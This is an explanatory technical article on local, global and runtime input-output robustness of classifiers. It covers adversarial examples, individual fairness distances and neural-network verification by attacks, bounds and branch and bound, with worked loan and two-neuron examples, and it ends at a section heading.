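# Local, global and runtime input-output robustness of classifiers

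## Robustness at one input, at all inputs and over one run

A classifier is a program that gives each input one of a fixed set of labels. It may name the object in a photograph, or mark a loan application "approve" or "reject". Input-output robustness requires similar inputs to get similar outputs. A photograph should keep its label when a few pixels change slightly, and two applicants with nearly identical finances should get the same answer. Local, global and runtime robustness all apply the same condition to pairs of inputs, but they cover different pairs. Local robustness covers one given input paired with inputs near it, global robustness covers every pair of possible inputs, and runtime robustness covers only pairs of inputs that a deployed classifier has received.

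"Robustness" on its own often means something much broader than input-output robustness. *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (Wang, Ai and colleagues, 2024) takes the accepted definition for AI systems from ISO standards, where it is the degree to which a system maintains its performance "under any circumstances", including harsh operating conditions and invalid data. Input-output robustness depends only on how a classifier's outputs compare with each other, not on whether they are correct, so a classifier that rejects every loan application is perfectly robust in this sense even though it is useless.

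### The condition on a pair

Gupta, Henzinger and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness*, write the classifier as a function D from a set X of inputs to a set Z of outputs. Each set has its own distance, d_X for inputs and d_Z for outputs. Given two positive constants ε and δ, the condition on two inputs x and x′ is:

if d_X(x, x′) ≤ ε, then d_Z(D(x), D(x′)) ≤ δ.

The input tolerance ε is the largest distance at which two inputs count as similar, and the output tolerance δ is the largest distance allowed between their outputs. Two inputs at distance ε or less form a close pair, and a close pair whose outputs differ by more than δ is a violating pair. The condition fails only on violating pairs, so it does not constrain pairs of inputs farther apart than ε.

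When the outputs are labels, the distance between them is usually set to 0 if they are equal and 1 if they differ. Any δ below 1 then requires close inputs to have the same label. The condition is also symmetric, in that neither input counts as the original and neither output counts as correct. A violating pair is therefore evidence of an inconsistency, but not of a mistake in either decision.

Many older definitions limit the change in output in proportion to the change in input, instead of using two fixed tolerances. A function D is Lipschitz with constant K if d_Z(D(x), D(x′)) ≤ K · d_X(x, x′) for every pair of inputs. Any such function also meets the pair condition with δ = Kε, because a close pair has d_X at most ε. The converse fails because the pair condition allows the outputs of two almost identical inputs to differ by the full δ, which a Lipschitz condition would not.

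### Which pairs have to meet it

All three robustness properties come from this one condition by changing the pairs it covers.

- Local robustness at an input x: the condition holds for x and every x′ in X.
- Global robustness: it holds for every x and every x′ in X.
- Runtime robustness of a run x₁, …, xₙ: it holds for every xᵢ and xⱼ in the run.

A run is the finite sequence of inputs a classifier has received, together with its outputs. Gupta and colleagues introduced runtime robustness in 2025, and they stress that it is a property of the run, not of the classifier. They call local and global robustness offline properties because these are evaluated before anyone knows which inputs will arrive, and the result stays the same until the classifier changes. Runtime robustness can hold for Monday's applications and fail for Tuesday's even if the classifier is unchanged.

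A global property applies to every x in X. If X is the set of all images of a certain size, most of its members look like static. *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* (2024) states that its own global property covers both meaningful inputs and meaningless noise. A global property therefore constrains a classifier on many inputs that no user will ever submit. Gupta and colleagues give this as a reason for the runtime version, because a classifier with violating pairs may still be acceptable if those pairs never occur in use.

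Papers differ in both their notation and how they measure output distance. *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) uses δ for the input tolerance and ε for the output tolerance, the reverse of Gupta and colleagues' usage. Its definition of global robustness limits how much the network's score for each label may differ between any two close inputs in a chosen region, which may be the whole input space. *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues, 2024) gives a general definition of global robustness that requires the label to stay the same. Both definitions are global because they quantify over all pairs of inputs, but a network can meet one and fail the other.

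### A loan classifier

Suppose a bank reduces each application to a number between 0 and 1, so that X = [0, 1], and approves it if the number is 0.50 or more. The distance between two applications is the difference between their numbers. Let ε be 0.05, and let any change of label count as too large.

The classifier is locally robust for an applicant at 0.70 because it approves every input within 0.05 of that value, from 0.65 to 0.75. It is not locally robust at 0.48, because it rejects 0.48 but approves 0.51, which is less than 0.05 away. Checking every possible x in the same way shows that local robustness fails from 0.45 up to, but not including, 0.55, and holds on the remaining nine tenths of the input space.

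A classifier fails global robustness if it has even one violating pair. The inputs 0.49 and 0.51 are such a pair, since they are 0.02 apart but get different labels. Moving the bank's threshold would hardly help, because there would be a similar pair on either side of the new threshold. Any classifier that uses two labels on a continuous scale has such pairs at its boundary, so workable global definitions allow exceptions.

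Local robustness at an input also does not guarantee local robustness at its neighbours. The classifier is locally robust at 0.58, and 0.53 is in that neighbourhood. But it is not locally robust at 0.53, because 0.49 is a neighbour of 0.53 and is classified differently. The check at 0.58 still passes because it compares 0.58 with its neighbours, not 0.53 with 0.49.

Suppose the classifier's first four applications are 0.20, 0.48, 0.70 and 0.90. It rejects the first two and approves the other two. The two nearest applications, 0.70 and 0.90, are 0.20 apart, so the run contains no close pair and is runtime robust. This holds even though the classifier is not locally robust at 0.48, because no other application near 0.48 has arrived yet.

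Then a fifth application arrives at 0.52, which is 0.04 from 0.48. The classifier approves it, so the run now contains a violating pair. If the fifth application had been 0.44 instead, it would also have formed a close pair with 0.48, but both would have had the same label and the run would have stayed robust.

No later application can undo the violation because, as Gupta and colleagues point out, every extension of a run that violates runtime robustness violates it too. The definition covers all pairs, so the order in which applications arrive affects when the violation appears but not whether the whole run is robust. If 0.52 and 0.48 had been the first two applications, the violation would have appeared at the bank's second decision.

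### Where the idea comes from

Several fields developed versions of the pair condition within a few years of each other, for quite different reasons. The best known comes from the study of adversarial examples, a term that Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They reasoned that an image classifier should be stable under tiny changes, since these do not alter what a picture shows. To find exceptions, they started from a correctly classified image and searched for the smallest change that would make the network output a chosen wrong label, while keeping every pixel value in its legal range. Exact solutions to this optimisation problem are hard to compute, so they used an approximate method.

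The search succeeded for every network and image tested. For AlexNet, an image-recognition network, the average distortion over 64 images was about 0.0065 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. The network labelled every altered image printed in the paper as "ostrich".

Random noise reduced accuracy much less than the optimised changes. On handwritten digits, Szegedy and colleagues added noise so strong that the digits were hardly readable, and the classifier still got 51% of them right. Optimised changes about a sixteenth of that size brought accuracy to zero. So violating pairs can lie all around an input even if random changes to it reveal few or none. This is a result about local robustness because each search began from one given image. Work on the phenomenon continues, for example in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), whose title states its thesis.

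Research on fairness started from the problem of discrimination. *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011), by Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, proposed that any two people who are similar with respect to a task should get similar treatment, an idea that *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) connects with Aristotle's "justice as consistency". Their classifier, which may be randomized, assigns each person a probability distribution over outcomes. The distance between any two people's distributions must be no greater than the distance between the people. This is a Lipschitz condition with constant 1, and it is a global property because it covers all pairs of people.

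With only two outcomes, the first distance between distributions that Dwork and colleagues consider is the difference between the two approval probabilities. Applicants at 0.49 and 0.51 in the loan example may therefore differ by at most 0.02 in their chance of approval. The threshold rule gives them chances of 0 and 1, which differ by far more than the condition allows. A lottery that approves each applicant with a probability equal to their number would meet the condition exactly, though applicants would probably object to it.

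Computer scientists had meanwhile been asking similar questions about ordinary software. In *Continuity and Robustness of Programs*, Chaudhuri, Gulwani and Lublinerman (2012) treat robustness as continuity, or as Lipschitz continuity when they want a number, and say that the most basic cause of jumps is the conditional branch. In a program of the form "if B then P1 else P2", an arbitrarily small change in the input can switch execution from P1 to P2. The branch causes no jump if its two sides agree where the switch happens. For example, the absolute value of x is −x below zero and x above it, and both expressions give 0 at the switch. The loan rule is also a branch, but its output jumps at 0.50 because one side is "approve" and the other is "reject".

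Another of their examples, a program that finds the shortest path through a network of roads, resembles a classifier. If each of N road lengths changes by at most some small amount, the length of the shortest path changes by at most N times that amount, but the path itself may change to an entirely different sequence of roads. Similarly, a classifier's score can move smoothly through 0.50 while its label flips.

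Some abrupt changes in a circuit's output are intended. A controller with a switch, for example, should change its behaviour abruptly when somebody throws the switch. In *Robustness of Sequential Circuits*, Doyen, Henzinger and colleagues therefore divide a circuit's inputs into control inputs and disturbances, and require continuity only with respect to disturbances. Henzinger, Otop and Samanta (2014), in *Lipschitz Robustness of Finite-state Transducers*, studied machines that turn one string of symbols into another and asked whether the output changes by at most K times the change in the input. No algorithm can decide this for all such machines, even deterministic ones, but they found a class for which a fast procedure exists. Thomas Henzinger co-wrote both papers and the 2025 paper on runtime robustness, so the work on classifiers follows fairly directly from the work on circuits.

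The name has also been used before in this field. *Input-Output Robustness of Software Systems*, an undated poster abstract, applies it to programs that process a stream of inputs. It adds a second requirement from control theory, that the effect of a temporary disturbance must disappear after finitely many steps. A classifier without memory always meets this requirement, because each output depends only on the current input.

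### One execution or two

Global robustness differs from local robustness by only one quantifier, but it is far harder to verify because showing a violation takes more evidence.

An execution is one pass of the classifier on one input. A single bad execution is enough to show that an ordinary safety property fails. Athavale and colleagues give the example of a network whose confidence (here, the highest probability among its labels) must never fall below some threshold. Finding one input with a lower confidence refutes the claim, without comparing that input to any other.

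Local robustness at a fixed input is a property of this kind. One query establishes that the loan classifier approves 0.70. With that output fixed, the property is that the classifier approves every input between 0.65 and 0.75. If it rejected 0.66, that one execution would show that the property is false. *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* (2023) explains that, because the class at the fixed reference input is known, executing the network once on another input is enough to judge whether that input is a counterexample.

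Global robustness has no reference input. Neither the classifier's rejection of 0.49 nor its approval of 0.51 is evidence against it alone, since a classifier that rejects everyone or approves everyone is globally robust. Refuting the property takes both executions together, which makes it a two-safety property. Two-safety properties are a kind of hyperproperty, a class that *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) introduced to express requirements, such as secure information flow, that properties of single executions cannot.

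A verifier, a program that tries to prove such properties, has to reason about both executions at once. The standard method is self-composition, in which the verifier joins the network to a copy of itself, feeds x to one and x′ to the other, and checks whether any close pair of inputs can produce outputs that are too far apart. Katz and colleagues encoded the problem this way in 2017 and found two difficulties. The copy doubles the number of variables and neurons. Also, because neither input stays near a known point, the verifier can simplify fewer neurons in advance and has to split the problem into more cases. Their tool could handle networks of several hundred nodes for local robustness and a few dozen for global robustness.

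The gap in network size between local and global verification has persisted. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) reports that local tools handle networks with thousands of neurons, while global verifiers before its own handled tens.

Runtime robustness can look like either kind, depending on what counts as an execution. If each decision is a separate execution, a violation requires two executions. But a deployed system makes its decisions one after another, so the whole run can also count as a single long execution. Runtime robustness is then an ordinary safety property, because a finite part of the execution shows the violation and nothing that follows can repair it. A monitor, a program that watches the decisions as they come, can therefore report a violation as soon as the second input of the pair arrives.

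The properties also require different access to the classifier. Katz and colleagues prove local or global robustness by translating the network into equations and constraints, so they need its weights. Disproving either property requires less, because query access is enough to show a violating pair. For runtime robustness, Gupta and colleagues treat the model as a black box and use only the run's inputs and outputs, which are finite and already known.

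| Property | What it is about | Pairs it covers | When to check it | Access to the model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Local robustness | The classifier at one given input x | x with every possible input | Before deployment, or whenever someone picks an x | For a proof, the model's internals; for a counterexample, queries |
| Global robustness | The classifier as a whole | Every pair of possible inputs | Before deployment | For a proof, the model's internals; for a counterexample, queries |
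| Runtime robustness | One run of the classifier | Every pair of inputs in the run | During the run, after each decision, or afterwards from a log | None beyond the recorded inputs and outputs |

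## Choosing what counts as a similar input and a different output

A robustness claim depends on a distance between inputs, a distance between outputs, and the tolerances ε and δ, all chosen before any check. Different choices turn the pair condition into different properties, which researchers study under separate names. Gupta and colleagues treat three of these properties as instances of the pair condition.

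| Property | Two inputs are close if | Usual requirement on the outputs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adversarial robustness | their pixel values are nearly equal | the same label |
| Semantic robustness | a second model represents them in nearly the same way | the same label |
| Individual fairness | they describe people who are alike in the respects that matter for the decision | the same label, or similar chances of each outcome |

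### Distances between images

Suppose two greyscale images of four pixels each, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), have the values (0.20, 0.50, 0.50, 0.90) and (0.23, 0.50, 0.46, 0.90). Their pixels differ by 0.03, 0, 0.04 and 0. The L∞ distance is the largest difference, 0.04. The L2 distance is the straight-line distance, √(0.03² + 0.04²) = 0.05. With ε = 0.045, the two images are a close pair under L∞ but not under L2.

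On larger images, the two norms can rank changes differently by size. An image in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, consists of 3,072 numbers. Changing every number by 8/255, a common L∞ tolerance for this set, gives an L∞ distance of about 0.031 and an L2 distance of about 1.74. Changing a single number from 0 to 1 gives a distance of 1 in both norms. L∞ therefore suits claims about faint changes spread over the whole image, while L2 allows stronger changes to a few pixels.

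*Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues, 2025) gives several reasons for using such norms. They are easy to compute and need no knowledge of the task, and an attack algorithm can easily stay within the limit. A public leaderboard also uses them to rank models. But a norm measures only the size of a change, not what the change does to the picture. In one of the paper's examples, noise, motion blur and altered saturation each have an L∞ size of 240/255, nearly the whole scale, yet the photograph still shows a rose hip. Another change of the same size gives the picture a different class.

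L2 distance can also be the same for a change that alters the true label and for noise that nobody would notice. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) replaced the goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple and, separately, added random noise of equal L2 size to the original. An ideal distance would place every input closer to all inputs with the same true label than to any input with a different one. Tramèr and colleagues prove that building such a distance is as hard as solving the classification task itself, because anyone who had it could label a new image by finding the nearest labelled example.

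Semantic robustness compares embeddings instead of pixels. An embedding is a list of numbers that a trained model computes to represent an input. If S is that model, the distance is d_X(x, x′) = ‖S(x) − S(x′)‖. Gupta and colleagues use the vision model DINOv2, which turns each image into 384 numbers, and set L2 tolerances of 7.5 or 12.5 depending on the image set. A photograph and a foggy copy of it can then count as similar even though most of their pixels differ. However, an embedding distance of 7.5 is hard to picture, whereas a pixel tolerance of 8/255 means eight steps of brightness. The practical way to set the embedding tolerance is to look at pairs of inputs just inside and just outside it.

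The embedding model can also be wrong. Muthukumar and colleagues state that all perceptual distances computed by neural networks are vulnerable to adversarial attack. If an attacker changes an image invisibly but moves its embedding far away, the two versions no longer form a close pair, and the classifier may label them differently without this counting as a violation. If two unrelated images get nearly the same embedding, giving them their correct, different labels counts as a violation. Ordinary damage to an image may have a similar effect. When Gupta and colleagues monitored classifiers on corrupted images, violations mostly became rarer as the corruption grew worse, and they suspect that the embeddings had moved more than ε apart. If a classifier appears more robust on more corrupted images, there is good reason to check the distance.

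Muthukumar and colleagues propose a measure that depends on the direction of a change as well as its size. For an image x, they find directions that lead to training examples with other labels. For each direction, they divide how far the change moves x that way by the distance to the edge of x's class in that direction, then take the largest result. The measure can also account for how different the classes are, so that mistaking one dog breed for another counts for less than mistaking a dog for a lorry. It needs no pretrained model, and in their experiments it separated harmless changes from harmful ones about as well as a leading distance measure based on a neural network.

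This measure does not quite fit the pair condition, though, because it is not symmetric. Suppose the loan applicants who truly deserve approval are those at 0.50 or above. Moving from 0.70 down to 0.65 goes a quarter of the way to the edge of the class, so the measure is 0.25, but moving from 0.65 up to 0.70 leads away from the edge, so it is 0. A local property can still use the measure because it has a fixed starting point, but a global or runtime property would need a rule for combining the two values.

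### Distances between people

For decisions about people, the distance has to ignore differences that should not affect the outcome. Dwork and colleagues require only that it is never negative, is the same in both directions, and is 0 between a person and themselves. Two different people can therefore also be at distance 0. They expect a regulator to impose the distance or a civil rights organisation to propose it, and they want it to be specific to the task, public and open to revision.

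*Fairify* (Biswas and Rajan, 2022) uses a definition that requires much less judgement. It divides a person's attributes into protected ones, such as race or sex, and the rest. A model violates the definition if two people differ in a protected attribute, agree in everything else and get different labels. A stricter version lets each unprotected attribute i differ by up to its own tolerance ε_i, such as five years for age. In both versions, differences in protected attributes never make two people dissimilar.

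The stricter version can be written as a single distance. The distance between two people is their largest difference in any unprotected attribute, after each difference is divided by its tolerance, and they are close if it is at most 1. The match is not exact, because Biswas and Rajan compare only people who differ in some protected attribute, while the pair condition would also cover two people of the same race and sex.

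The loan classifier from the previous section passes the basic definition but fails the stricter one with a tolerance of 0.05. Its only input is one number per applicant, so a man and a woman with the same number always get the same answer, and it passes the basic definition automatically. It fails the stricter one because it rejects a man at 0.49 and approves a woman at 0.51. *Data Quality in Edge Machine Learning* (2024) calls the basic definition's rule that people are similar if their non-sensitive attributes are identical "too permissive", because an attribute such as a zip code can correlate strongly with ethnicity. If the bank's number depends on where applicants live, the basic definition will not detect it.

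Unscaled features can also make very different inputs count as similar. Suppose a bank describes applicants by income in euros and age in years and uses plain L2 distance. Someone aged 25 who earns €30,000 is then about 108 from someone aged 65 who earns €30,100, but 200 from another 25-year-old who earns €30,200. With separate tolerances of €1,000 and five years, only the two 25-year-olds count as close. Features without a numerical order need their own rule. Athavale and colleagues set the distance between two categories to 0 if they are equal and 1 otherwise, and use a separate tolerance for each feature. If the bank instead included this 0-or-1 distance in its L2 distance, a change of occupation would count only as much as one euro of income. Reading a few dozen of the closest pairs usually exposes this kind of mistake.

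Agreeing on the right weights is harder than noticing absurd ones. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) gives the example of a company with three applicants for two jobs. One has a bachelor's degree and a year of relevant experience, and another has a master's degree and the same experience. The company cannot say whether these two are closer to each other than to the third unless it has already chosen how to measure the distance between applicants.

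In *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, Binns (2020) says this difficulty has arguably held back the practical use of individual fairness. He describes attempts to learn a distance from data, or from a panel of ethical experts who compare pairs of candidates. *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) proposes asking a panel about only a small sample of pairs, but notes that no sample can guarantee fairness on all the other pairs. *Providing a Philosophical Critique and Guidance of Fairness Metrics* (2021) mentions a human arbiter as another option.

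### Distances between outputs

Many classifiers compute a score and then turn it into a label, so a robustness claim can be about either one. Suppose the bank's program uses each applicant's number as the score. With labels as outputs, the program is not globally robust, because pairs such as 0.49 and 0.51 get different labels even though their scores differ by only 0.02. If the output is the score and δ is 0.05, every close pair passes, so the program is globally robust.

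A classifier can also be robust in its labels but not in its scores. Suppose another bank's score jumps from 0.60 to 0.95 between applicants at 0.70 and 0.74. Both are approved, so their labels agree, but their scores differ by 0.35. This is harmless if the bank uses the score only to approve or reject. If the score also sets the interest rate, the applicants can reasonably object to being offered different rates. The output distance should therefore compare the outputs that people act on.

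Some classifiers assign each person a chance of approval instead of a fixed label. Two people's outputs can then be compared by subtracting one chance from the other, which gives 0.01 both for 1% and 2% and for 50% and 51%. Dwork and colleagues also consider a second distance, the logarithm of the largest ratio between the two people's chances of any outcome. It is about 0.69 for 1% and 2%, but only 0.02 for 50% and 51%. This distance suits rare outcomes, where an applicant may care that someone similar had double the chance.

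The choice also affects how to scale the distance between people. Dwork and colleagues' Lipschitz condition allows two people's chances to differ by at most the distance between them. Chances never differ by more than 1, so the condition with plain differences places no limit on pairs of people at distance 1 or more. They therefore say that very dissimilar people should be at a distance close to 1, and similar people at a distance very close to 0.

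Some outputs have an order. Suppose a bank lends nothing to applicants who score below 0.40, €5,000 from 0.40 up to 0.60, and €10,000 from 0.60. If any two different amounts count as different labels, the inputs 0.39 and 0.41 are a violating pair. If the output distance is instead the difference in euros and δ is €5,000, the bank passes with ε = 0.05, because the loans for two inputs that close differ by at most €5,000. Gupta and Kamble (2018), in *Individual Fairness in Hindsight*, also use the fact that borrowers prefer larger loans and convicts prefer shorter sentences. Under their one-sided rule, a decision must be at least about as favourable as earlier decisions on similar people, but it may be better. A bank may therefore become more generous over time. This makes the order of applications matter, unlike under the symmetric pair condition.

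### How small and how large ε can be

If ε is smaller than the smallest gap between possible inputs, any classifier that always gives the same input the same label is trivially robust. Image files usually store each pixel value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so when values are scaled to the range 0 to 1, two different images differ by at least 1/255, about 0.0039, in some value. A tolerance of 0.003 therefore leaves no other images to compare. At ε = 1/255 under L∞, each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image can stay the same or move one step up or down, which gives up to 3³⁰⁷² images to check. Under L2, only one value can change, which leaves at most 6,144 neighbours.

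There is also an upper limit on ε. If two inputs within ε of each other truly belong to different classes, a robust classifier gives them the same label, so at least one label is wrong. The limit is tighter for local robustness. Suppose an image of a cat and an image of a dog are 0.05 apart and ε is 0.031. The two images are more than ε apart, but an image halfway between them is within ε of both, and its label cannot match both correct labels. A classifier that labels both images correctly therefore cannot be locally robust at both unless they are more than 2ε apart.

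Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured how far apart the classes are in four image sets. For each image they found the nearest training image with a different label, using the L∞ distance.

| Image set | Smallest distance between classes, within the training images | Smallest distance from a test image to a training image of another class | Usual ε |
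| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.031 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet (photographs) | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.005 |

All these distances are greater than 2ε. The researchers first removed a few duplicates with conflicting labels and some very noisy images. For SVHN, they removed three of the 73,257 training images.

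They also proved that such separation makes a robust and accurate classifier possible. Suppose any two examples from different classes are at least 2r apart, and a classifier assigns each input to the class with the nearest member. An example is at distance 0 from its own class and at least 2r from every other. Moving it by less than r changes each of these distances by less than r, so its own class remains the closest. The classifier still switches labels somewhere between the classes, so it is robust at the examples but not globally. Its existence also doesn't guarantee that anyone can find it from a limited set of examples. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) shows that robust learning can fail even when a perfectly robust classifier exists and ordinary learning reaches perfect accuracy.

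*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) relies on the measured distances to treat different classes as farther apart than the usual tolerances. But those distances describe only the images in the datasets. Tramèr and colleagues had already tested other images by altering MNIST digits, within a set L∞ distance ε, to make people read a different digit. They showed the results to 40 people and counted an alteration as successful if at least 70% of the viewers agreed on a new label. At ε = 0.3, less than half the separation that Yang and colleagues measured, 21% of the automatically altered digits succeeded. At ε = 0.4, 37% of the automatically altered digits succeeded, as did 88% of the 50 digits that one of the researchers altered by hand.

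A robust classifier has to get such digits wrong. One model had a proven accuracy of at least 87% on the test set under any change of up to 0.4. It kept the original label on 96% of the automatically altered digits, as the proof would suggest, but its labels matched the human viewers' on only 63% of those digits and on 12% of the hand-made ones. The proof was correct, but the tolerance was too large for the task. Ordinary test accuracy did not reveal the problem because the test set contains no such digits.

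Choosing a smaller ε can exclude images of a different class, but it can also exclude harmless changes. Let ε* be the distance from an image to the nearest one of a different class. With pixel norms, some harmless changes, such as strong noise, are larger than ε*. A classifier that is robust for an ε below ε* may therefore still mislabel the noisy image, and raising ε above ε* would require it to give the same label to images of different classes.

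Later work found the same problem at the standard tolerance for CIFAR-10, even though 8/255 is far below half the distance between its classes. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained a model that classified 73.71% of the 10,000 test images correctly under attack. Three members of the team and GPT-4 classified the 2,629 altered images that the model got wrong. The team judged that 727 of these no longer fitted their original label, because they either showed no clear object or seemed to show a different one. They estimate that people would score about 90% on the whole attacked test set. The panel of three colleagues was small, but the result makes 100% a doubtful target at this ε.

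### Who decides which differences count

The principle "treat like cases alike" leaves open which cases are alike. Binns points out that a deterministic model always gives identical inputs identical outputs, so in one sense it is already consistent. Whether it also treats similar inputs consistently depends on the distance used to measure similarity. Suppose a bank decides that applicants from different postcodes are never similar. It can then reject everyone from one district and approve everyone from the next without treating any two similar applicants differently. Dwork and colleagues acknowledge that their method works the same way whether or not the distance is correct. They also note that some college admissions offices add points to the test scores of disadvantaged students, which amounts to changing the distance on purpose.

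They reply that institutions already compare people, for instance through credit scores, and that publishing the distance lets others dispute it. Gupta and Kamble accept that their own definition has the same problem. They argue that an organisation should still satisfy it under some reasonable distance, ideally one it has announced, because otherwise it could easily be accused of discrimination. This does not make consistency sufficient for fairness, but it answers the objection that consistency is an empty requirement. To pass the check, the bank with the postcode rule would have to state in writing that applicants from different districts are not similar, and a regulator could reject that definition of similarity without examining any loan decisions.

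## Checking robustness around a given input

To check local robustness at an input x, a program looks for either a counterexample (an input within ε of x that gets a different label) or a proof that none exists. The usual procedure has three steps, each needing more computation than the last. First, an attack searches for a counterexample. If it finds none, a fast calculation bounds the scores that the classifier can produce near x. If the bound is too loose to prove that no counterexample exists, a complete verifier splits the problem into smaller cases and solves each one.

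| Step | Result | What it proves about x |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attack | Finds a counterexample | Not locally robust |
| Attack | Finds nothing | Nothing |
| Bound | Rules out every other label | Locally robust |
| Bound | Leaves another label possible | Nothing |
| Complete verifier | Proves every case | Locally robust |
| Complete verifier | Finds a counterexample in some case | Not locally robust |
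| Complete verifier | Runs out of time ("unknown") | Nothing |

### Searching for a counterexample

A network with two neurons is small enough to check by hand. It takes two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), where ReLU(z) is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. It outputs "yes" if the result is 0.85 or more and "no" otherwise.

At (0.47, 0.10) the output is 0.57 + 0.37 = 0.94, so the answer is "yes". Let ε be 0.05 in the L∞ distance, so that each number may move by up to 0.05. Both sums stay positive in this neighbourhood, so the output is 2x₁, which drops below 0.85 when x₁ is below 0.425. Since x₁ ranges from 0.42 to 0.52, counterexamples fill one twentieth of the neighbourhood. Twenty random points would miss all of them with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 36%.

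Projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard attack, uses the slope of the output instead of guessing. Here the output falls by 2 for each unit decrease in x₁, and x₂ has no effect. The attack therefore lowers x₁ to the edge of the neighbourhood, at 0.42, where the output is 0.84 and the answer is "no". In a larger network the slope varies from point to point, so PGD takes many small steps, moves back into the neighbourhood whenever a step leaves it, and restarts from other random points.

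Anyone can check a counterexample without trusting the program that found it. They only have to run the classifier on both inputs, compare the labels and measure the distance between the inputs.

A failed attack is much weaker evidence, even if the attack was a good one. The annual competition for verifiers includes a benchmark, SoundnessBench, whose designers hid counterexamples where PGD has difficulty finding them. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest results. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry that runs PGD and then computes some bounds that take little compute, found no counterexamples in the benchmark's 60 problems. The competition's winner, α,β-CROWN, found 45.

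### Bounding the output by hand

At (0.5, 0.2) the two-neuron network's output is 0.7 + 0.3 = 1.0, so it answers "yes". With the same ε of 0.05, x₁ lies in [0.45, 0.55] and x₂ in [0.15, 0.25]. The simplest bound follows these intervals through the network one operation at a time:

1. x₁ + x₂ lies in [0.60, 0.80].
2. x₁ − x₂ lies in [0.20, 0.40].
3. Both intervals are positive, so ReLU leaves them unchanged.
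4. The output lies in [0.80, 1.20].

The threshold of 0.85 is inside the last interval, so the calculation does not prove that the classifier is robust around this input. An output of 0.80 is impossible, because the first sum reaches 0.60 only if x₂ is 0.15 and the second reaches 0.20 only if x₂ is 0.25. Interval arithmetic does not account for both neurons receiving the same x₂.

A better calculation keeps the inputs as symbols. Since both sums are positive, the output is (x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₁, which lies in [0.90, 1.10]. This interval is above 0.85, so the network classifies every input in the neighbourhood as "yes" and is locally robust at (0.5, 0.2). The calculation covers infinitely many inputs, which testing them one at a time cannot do.

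The network was equally robust in both calculations, but the first bound was too loose to show it. In *Cascading Robustness Verification*, Maleki and Adibi (2026) call such cases false negatives. The opposite error, certifying robustness that the network lacks, cannot occur if the bound is mathematically valid and the program computes it correctly, because a valid bound includes every output the network can produce.

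With more than two labels, the check bounds the margin, which is the score of the current label minus the highest score of any other. If the lowest possible margin in the neighbourhood is above 0, the label cannot change there. Other certificates that take little compute use a Lipschitz constant for the margin.

### Splitting a problem into cases

Tracking the inputs was easy at (0.5, 0.2) because both sums stayed positive. At (0.36, 0.36) the output is 0.72 and the answer is "no", so robustness with ε = 0.05 requires the output to stay below 0.85. The first sum is still positive, in [0.62, 0.82], but the second, x₁ − x₂, lies in [−0.10, 0.10], so the second ReLU may pass its input on or return 0. In verification, a neuron that can do either is called unstable.

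Interval arithmetic gives an upper limit of 0.82 + 0.10 = 0.92, which is too high. A linear bound replaces the unstable ReLU with a straight line that is never below it. On [−0.10, 0.10], the lowest such line is 0.5z + 0.05, where z is x₁ − x₂. The output is then at most 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 0.05. Since x₁ and x₂ are each at most 0.41, this gives a limit of 0.87, which is closer but still above 0.85.

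Branch and bound removes the difficulty by treating the two behaviours of the neuron separately:

- If x₁ − x₂ is 0 or more, the output is 2x₁, which is at most 0.82.
- If x₁ − x₂ is below 0, the second ReLU returns 0 and the output is x₁ + x₂, which is at most 0.82.

Every input in the neighbourhood falls into one of the two cases, and the answer is "no" in both, so the network is locally robust at (0.36, 0.36).

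*Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma and Urban, 2026) describes the general algorithm, which keeps a list of unresolved cases that starts with only the original problem. For each case, the algorithm searches for a counterexample and stops if it finds one. Otherwise it computes a bound. If the bound proves the case, the algorithm removes it from the list. If not, it picks a ReLU that could still be either active or inactive and replaces the case with two new ones, one for each possibility. Robustness is proved once the list is empty.

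Each split can double the work. Thirty unstable neurons allow over a billion combinations, although a good bound often settles many of them at once. The problem is NP-hard, so a method that is fast on every network is unlikely to exist. Practical verifiers therefore have a time limit, after which they return "unknown". A verifier is complete if it would always decide eventually, though this may take longer than the user can wait.

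A verifier can split on the choice of changed pixels as well as on ReLUs. *FOCUSBRANCH* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) does this for L0 distance, which is the number of pixels that differ between two images, by whatever amount. If an attacker may change any five pixels of a 28 × 28 image, there are about 2.4 trillion ways to choose them. Each case specifies a group of pixels and how many of the changed ones must come from it. When a bound cannot prove a case, the program uses smaller groups or fixes one more changed pixel, and it sends any cases left at the end to an exact solver. With five changed pixels, it verified 87.2% of the candidate problems on fully connected networks and 85.9% on convolutional ones, compared with 42.5% and 61.4% for the strongest earlier tool.

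### Reading "unknown" correctly

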